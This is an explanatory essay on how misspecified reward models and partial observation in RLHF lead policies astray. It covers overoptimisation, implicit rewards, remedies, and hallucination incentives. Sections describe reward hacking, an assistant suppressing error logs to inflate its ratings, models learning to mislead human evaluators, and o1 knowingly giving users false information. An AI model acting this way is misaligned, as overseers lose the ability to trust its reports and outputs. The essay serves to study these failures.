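Suppose that 0.1% of the original policy's answers cite an invented source. The reward model overrates these answers by 10 points and correctly scores all other answers at 0. Its average error on the original policy's answers is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. But if β = 1, the share of the new policy's answers that cite an invented source is

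> 0.001 × e^10 / (0.001 × e^10 + 0.999) = 0.96

The average error on the new policy's answers is therefore 9.6. A test on the original policy's answers would reveal little of this error, because a set of 1,000 comparisons would contain only about two answers of this kind.

Rarer mistakes can do as much damage with an even smaller average error. If a fraction p of the original answers have a certain flaw, flawed answers make up half of the new policy's output once the reward model overrates them by β ln((1 − p)/p). With β = 1 and a flaw that occurs once in a million answers, overrating them by 13.8 points is enough, and the average error over the original answers is then 0.000014. A small enough average error would be safe for a fixed list of possible answers, but how small depends on how rare the rarest answer is, and a language model can write answers that are almost arbitrarily improbable.

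Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy. The subtitle of Fluri and colleagues' 2025 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* sums up the problem: "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". They trace the problem to the shift in what the policy writes, as do Ackermann and colleagues, who show that unlimited comparisons would not remove it if no setting of the reward model matches people's judgements exactly. With more data, the reward model approaches the best fit to the original policy's answers, but the best fit to the new policy's answers is generally different. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes the problem as decision-making under misspecification, which is the same problem the learner with the coin had.

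Small errors in a learned reward can also do more harm when an agent acts over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay in a useful intermediate state or go on to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The learned reward wrongly gives the agent M/20 for each step in the intermediate state. Suppose M is 100, the ordinary state earns nothing, and the agent spends 1,000 steps there after each success. Pursuing the goal then earns about 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step under the learned reward, so an agent trained on that reward never reaches the goal.

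### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies can then get arbitrarily high scores from the reward model while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and doing no better than it by the true standard.

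For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Errors larger than 1,000 occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.08. A policy that raises the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also gains about 20 points, with a divergence of 0.00015. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 could add at most √(2 × 0.08) = 0.4 to the average error.

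Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which a KL penalty works. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined the scores of two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked close to a bell curve, though one sample of random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would fool the larger reward model. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 points.

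This is reassuring about the most extreme failure, but the second condition is harder to meet. Kwa and colleagues think errors are probably not independent of true value. Smaller errors can also do damage, since an error of 10 points was enough for the invented sources to come to dominate.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic measurements in 2023. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell, an effect researchers call overoptimisation.

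The example with invented sources produces the same kind of curve if another 10% of the original policy's answers are truly worth 3 points and the reward model scores them correctly.

| β | KL divergence | Share citing an invented source | Average score by the reward model | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.3% | 0.91 | 0.68 |
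| 2 | 0.54 | 9.9% | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 88% | 9.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | Over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model's score rises all the way down the table, so engineers who watched only that score would stop too late.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as the divergence, K. They model answers as having independent true values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let p be the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

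> σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first part of the limit comes from the bell curve, as in the comparison with heavy tails. The second part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second part from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

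To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and selected among them by the reward model's score. As the formula predicts, the best gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted the growth about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow. Aouad and colleagues selected from existing answers without training a policy, and they used a model in place of people.

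*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, and each policy's own starting model was the reward model. Within a few hundred training steps, the expert's scores stopped rising and began to fall. Even with training stopped at about the right moment, the policies achieved only 8% and 39% of the improvement possible when the expert scored every output. Agreement between the reward model and the expert also fell as training went on.

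These experiments use models as judges, but *It Takes Two* (2024) compares a reward model with human judges. People chose between answers from two trained policies, and the reward model scored the other answer higher about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models did not solve the problem. Some of the answers may have been so close in quality that two people might also disagree.

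### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still barely improve the policy trained on it. Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly, but with β = 1, the optimal policy under the first model raises the probability of the best answer from 33.3% to only 33.7%, while the optimal policy under the second raises it to 51%.

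*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that training is slow when a reward model's scores for the policy's own outputs have low variance. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Training with some perfectly accurate reward models is therefore slower than training with some that rank almost every pair of outputs wrongly.

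They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made one reward model perfectly accurate but with a variance of only 0.11. True reward rose more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones, which had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is usually unhelpful. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

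Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies and found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much. A designer therefore can't fully judge a goal model without knowing which policy it will train.

Accuracy also has the weakness of counting all ranking errors equally. If the reward model overrates an answer that the policy almost never gives, the error may have no effect, or it may cause a serious failure like the invented sources. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting errors by the harm they do during training. The weighted measures usually predicted the final policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

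### Implicit rewards as a measure of disagreement

The formula for the optimal policy also works backwards. For any policy π, we can calculate the reward function for which π would be optimal:

> implicit reward of y = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. To measure how far the policy and its reward model disagree about a pair of answers, we can subtract the difference between the answers' implicit rewards from the difference between their scores.

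Suppose training stops when half of the policy's answers cite an invented source. With β = 1, the implicit reward of such an answer exceeds that of an ordinary one by ln(0.5/0.001) − ln(0.5/0.999) = 6.9. The difference under the reward model is 10, so the disagreement is 3.1. If training continues to the optimum, the disagreement falls to zero and 96% of answers cite an invented source. The disagreement therefore measures how closely the policy fits the reward model, but not whether the reward model is right.

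*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) separates these questions by bounding the loss from RLHF by the sum of two terms. The first is the largest disagreement between the true reward and the reward model about any pair of answers, and the second is the largest disagreement between the reward model and the policy. In the example, more training reduces the second term from 3.1 to 0 and leaves the first at 10.

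Most measurements of implicit rewards come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Training adjusts the policy so that its implicit reward predicts people's choices. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) calculated implicit rewards for policies trained this way and found that they correlated only weakly with an outside reward model's scores on a large public set of comparisons. The outside model gave some answers that the policy strongly favoured much lower scores than their rivals. The implicit rewards of two policies, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, correlated strongly with each other.

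This shows that two goal estimates can differ greatly on the same pairs of answers. It doesn't show how far a policy drifts from its own reward model, because these policies never trained on the outside reward model. Deng and colleagues chose training data by favouring pairs for which both estimates agreed on a clear winner. Models trained on 10% of the data, chosen this way, did 3 to 8 percentage points better on a standard chat benchmark than models trained on all of it.

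*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses the disagreement between the policy and the reward model to choose training data. It subtracts the size of the policy's implicit margin from the size of the reward model's margin and favours pairs with a large remainder, because the policy still has something to learn from them. That makes sense if the reward model is reliable, but if the reward model strongly prefers an answer with an invented source and the policy doesn't, the method would favour that pair too.

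An implicit reward performs worse on unfamiliar data than a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this to its greater reliance on superficial cues in the wording. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports an average drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% across five kinds of unfamiliar data.

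The implicit reward also measures how much training changed the probability of an answer, so it can favour an answer that the policy is still unlikely to give. Suppose the original policy gave a good answer with probability 0.001 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and training made the good answer ten times as likely without changing the bad one. The implicit reward favours the good answer, but the policy still gives the bad one ten times as often. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), even mild ranking errors in the original policy can be almost impossible for DPO to correct, and in practice it rarely reverses them.

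### How well the remedies work

A KL penalty serves part of the purpose of Everitt and Hutter's consistency rule by keeping the policy near answers that people have checked. However, it limits all change equally. In the table above, β = 2 gives the best true average, but nobody could identify it without knowing the true values. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in line with ln(pM), so a hundred times as many comparisons would allow only 4.6 more units of divergence. In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, choosing β carefully improved the gold score, but less than refitting the reward model did.

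Ensembles use several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models overrate an invented source by 10, 10 and 1 points. With β = 1, a policy trained on their average of 7 puts invented sources in 52% of its answers. Pessimistic scoring uses the lowest of the three scores, which reduces the share to 0.3%. But if all three models learned from the same comparisons and overrate invented sources by 10, neither averaging nor pessimistic scoring helps. Pessimistic scoring can also miss real improvements. If the models give a truly better answer 3, 3 and 0, it scores 0, and training doesn't steer the policy toward it. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Zhu and others proved in 2023 that a pessimistic version of the Bradley–Terry fit can succeed where the ordinary one fails, if the data cover the right kinds of answers.

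*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these methods over four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy generated new answers, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the models from all rounds was no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and pessimistic scoring improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method, fitting one reward model to the comparisons from every round.

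Refitting the reward model on new outputs deals with the cause more directly. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200. When they refitted the reward model and restarted each round from the original policy, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth. Restarting mattered because policies that had already overoptimised were hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

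Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model without collecting new comparisons by giving more weight to old comparisons between answers that the new policy is likely to write. In principle this corrects for the shift, but the old data must include relevant comparisons. In the example, the new policy is 957 times as likely as the original to invent sources, so the two answers with invented sources in a set of 1,000 comparisons would get enormous weight. To avoid relying so heavily on a few examples, the researchers flattened the weights until even a millionfold difference between them shrank to about 1.4%.

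| Study and task | How the reward model changed | Result with a fixed reward model | Result with refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | Reweighted old comparisons | Won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries | Won 73.6% |
| Ye and Benton, stories | Learned from the expert's written gradings of new outputs | 8% of the possible improvement | About 80% to 100% |
| Ye and Benton, research plans | Learned from the expert's written gradings of new outputs | 39% of the possible improvement | 100% |

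Reweighting may not explain all of the gain in the first row. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

Ye and Benton's results are stronger evidence for refitting, although they ran each method only once or twice. For stories, they achieved the full improvement with a third of the gradings it would take for the expert to score everything, and about 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. For research plans, a tenth was enough for the full improvement. The content of the feedback also mattered, because when the reward model for stories learned only from the expert's numerical scores, overoptimisation returned within 200 steps of every refit.

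Refitting also lets the policy influence its reward model, since the next one learns from the policy's answers. A frozen reward model rules this out. The usual training doesn't reward the policy for steering later refits, but an agent trained to maximise its score across several rounds could gain by doing so. The experiments don't test this. Their judges were also all stronger models than the policies they judged, so the experiments don't show how well refitting works if the policy can produce errors that its evaluator misses.

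## When a policy knows things its evaluator does not

An evaluator can miss an error when the policy acts on information the evaluator never sees. A coding assistant may read web pages and run commands in the background, while the person rating it sees only a short log. Here, a policy "knows" something only in the sense that its behaviour depends on it. The reward model learns from ratings that reflect what people believe happened, so a policy can raise its score by changing those beliefs.

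### Raters who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe such a rater with a belief function, B(s | o). This is the probability that the rater gives to a full course of events, s, after seeing only the observations, o. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the rater thinks the observations are worth

> Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The rater chooses between two sets of observations by comparing these apparent values, with random mistakes as in the Bradley–Terry model. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had judged the events themselves, so it trains the policy to maximise apparent value.

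In one of their examples, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card. Drivers alone are worth 1, and drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A failed attempt brings the total down to −4 if the log shows the error, and to −5 if the assistant suppresses it. The log of a suppressed failure looks exactly like the log of an assistant that stopped after installing the drivers. The rater's suspicion is the probability she gives to a suppressed failure when she sees this log.

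| What the assistant does | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

A rater with 50% suspicion values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. She prefers that to a visible failure, which she values at −4, so RLHF trains the assistant to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant's policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average.

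If CUDA rarely installs and the rater is very suspicious, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping looks to the rater like a hidden failure, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the error to show that it isn't hiding one. This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true value and the rater underestimates that value by less.

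Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't the best and rejects one that is, provided the same events always produce the same observations. For any policy,

> apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF picks has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

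A gap in the rater's beliefs explains this example better than a badly specified reward does. She would score every outcome correctly if she saw it, but she mistakenly reads the short log the same way whatever policy she is rating. If she knew that the assistant suppressed every error, she would value that log at −5 and the policy at its true 3. Conservation of expected evidence implies that apparent value equals true value for any rater who knows the policy and updates correctly. The equality fails under RLHF because B stays fixed while the policy changes.

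Designers could treat the problem as one of reward and make suppression cost more. But the rater subtracts the penalty only to the extent that she suspects suppression. If suppressing an error costs r instead of 1, the assistant logs its errors only if

> suspicion × (5 + r) > 5

With 50% suspicion, r has to exceed 5. With 10% suspicion, it has to exceed 45.

### Recovering the true goal

Suppose the designers know B exactly. With enough comparisons, they can work out the apparent value of every log, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the best policy. More than one goal may still fit. Let D(s) be any change to the true values that some reward function over states could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the true values, again apart from a constant, exactly when the only D that satisfies

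> Σ B(s | o) D(s) = 0 for every o

is zero everywhere.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched error messages off. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices also fit a goal that values success with messages off 1,000 points more and success with messages on 1,000 points less. An assistant that learned this goal would switch the messages off. The paper's other main example, about installing Python and a package for it, doesn't have this ambiguity.

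Lang and colleagues simulated four cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for B found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the goal was still ambiguous in that case. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed B causes only a small error in the inferred values. This guarantee weakens when the feedback nearly leaves the goal ambiguous.

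This is a proof of concept in very small worlds. In practice B differs between people, and nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the rater's beliefs about features that matter to the reward. They also suggest letting people question the policy about what happened, but that requires translating the policy's internal representation of the world into terms people understand.

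### Wrong answers that persuade people

People can also miss errors that are in plain view if checking takes too long. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 sampled problems per task.

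For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
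|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The last column counts only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder problems don't explain the result. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, so they weren't making less effort. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the question task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found it more convincing afterwards.

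When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that a badly specified reward explains much of the result. The programming model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and it learned to pass easy tests. A gap in beliefs could explain the result only if the model also had information that the evaluators lacked, but in the question task it seems to have had less than they did.

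Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found this by inspecting the code. During training, the software cut each passage to about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model could only judge how convincing an argument sounded.

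Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return, so the older language model or its prompts may have contributed. They retrained in only one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the corrected model's remaining errors are unusually convincing. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

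In a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defend the setup as realistic. They say that popular training software often truncates text and that real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes. That is a fair point about hurried people, but the evaluators in the study did have the passage, so a reward model without it imitated them poorly. The critics accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback.

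Better evidence for a gap in beliefs would show that a model had the right information when it misled someone. A blog post about Lang and colleagues' paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cites the system card for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 safety report on the model. OpenAI built a simple monitor to look for cases in which o1 knowingly gave a user false information or left out something crucial, and Lang and colleagues cite the card as showing that o1 sometimes did both. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can show that the reasoning contradicts the answer, but not whether the model learned to mislead from raters who saw too little or from a reward that would have favoured the false answer anyway.

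### What raters think the agent can do

A rater may see everything an agent did and still be wrong about what it can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer route away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short route, and a car that drives poorly may go over the edge if it learns from this preference.

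In their preference model, the rater imagines a policy that the agent will follow after training. An action's advantage is how much better it would be to take that action and then follow the imagined policy than to follow that policy from the start. The rater chooses between two behaviours as in the Bradley–Terry model, but compares the discounted sums of their actions' advantages instead of the behaviours' scores.

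Suppose a safe action is worth 0. A risky one leads to a further decision, in which the agent gains 10 if it chooses well and loses 10 if it chooses badly. A rater who thinks the agent will choose well 80% of the time values the risky action at 6 and recommends it. If the trained agent chooses well only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on such losses. Suppose a rater's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate that would have led to the best trained policy. The policy then loses at most

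> δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that raters compare single actions without random mistakes and that the agent obeys every preference. The paper extends the bound to several misjudged actions by using the largest δ, but this seems to require that the rater misjudge no more than one action in each state. If a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0, a rater who values them at 0.4 and 0.6 is wrong by only 0.6 about each, but following that rater's preference loses 1.

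The ideal belief is also hard for a rater to form, because it concerns a policy that doesn't exist yet and that depends on the rater's own answers. In a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent made random moves at a fixed rate, simulated raters with a correct belief about that rate produced the best policy at three of the four rates tested. At a rate of 10%, raters who wrongly assumed the agent never moved at random did better, with an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who assumed the correct rate.

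To test whether such beliefs affect real people, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Participants then chose between pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. The researchers recruited 259 people and analyzed data from 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups.

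People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident in, so the result may not hold for ordinary ratings.

Dandekar and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in beliefs about the car. In written comments, participants who had seen the crash did rate its abilities lower. But a crash video might also make people care more about safety, which would be a change in their goals. The comments wouldn't show that because the question was about the car's skills, so the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test this by telling both groups afterwards that the car had been replaced by an excellent driver and checking whether their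 preferences still differed.

### Answers the trainers know and the model does not

Trainers can also know something that the model doesn't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training language models on such knowledge teaches them to hallucinate, or make up plausible falsehoods. His example, as The Decoder reports it, is a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Training the model to answer *Solo* teaches it to report what it knows if it knows the title, but to produce a title anyway if it doesn't. Trainers who write "I don't know" instead can teach the model to withhold something it does know. They can't tell which mistake they are making, because they don't know what the model knows.

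Goldberg (2023) concludes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that models must be trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation to answer questions of fact. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scorer marks them, so invented answers tend to score badly. Goldberg applies the same reasoning to training one model to copy another's answers. The copy learns to make up answers when only the original knew the facts, and to decline questions it could have answered itself.

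The experiments mostly support the claim about imitation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. Trainers can therefore change those answers, for instance by labelling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know".

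Explanations other than Schulman's also fit. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a model that has learned new facts becomes more likely to give the new answers even in irrelevant contexts. That looks more like overgeneralising particular facts than learning a habit of guessing.

The claim that reinforcement learning cures hallucination has weaker support. One of Goldberg's readers pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, which Schulman co-wrote, models trained only to imitate people hallucinated less than models that had also gone through RLHF. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and raters may lack the information to check a claim. A model that learns from such ratings may learn to avoid only the made-up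 answers that its raters can catch.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models guess, and its explanation doesn't require the model and its grader to believe different things. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of someone's birthday therefore expects 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from saying "I don't know". Guessing is its best choice even if the grader knows the right date and the model's 20% estimate is accurate. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine score answers this way, and the tenth may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims.

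Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right then expects

> c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.5, the expected score for guessing the birthday is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model scores higher by saying it doesn't know. Goldberg suggested a similar scheme earlier, with a low score for declining to answer and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer.

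Kalai and colleagues describe a plain case of a badly specified reward, since changing how answers are scored removes the incentive to guess without anyone having to learn anything new. But they also show that some errors come from the original training on text, before anyone scores an answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Trainers who then reward answers without knowing which ones the model can support may add to those errors in the way Schulman describes.

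The two accounts can both be right, but they predict different results from the same change in training. Suppose trainers could find out exactly what a model knows and teach it to answer only the questions it knows the answers to. On Schulman's account, most of the hallucinations that come from imitation should disappear. Kalai and colleagues would expect this model to score worse on standard benchmarks than an otherwise identical model that guesses, so developers who choose models by those scores would still have a reason to prefer the guessing model.
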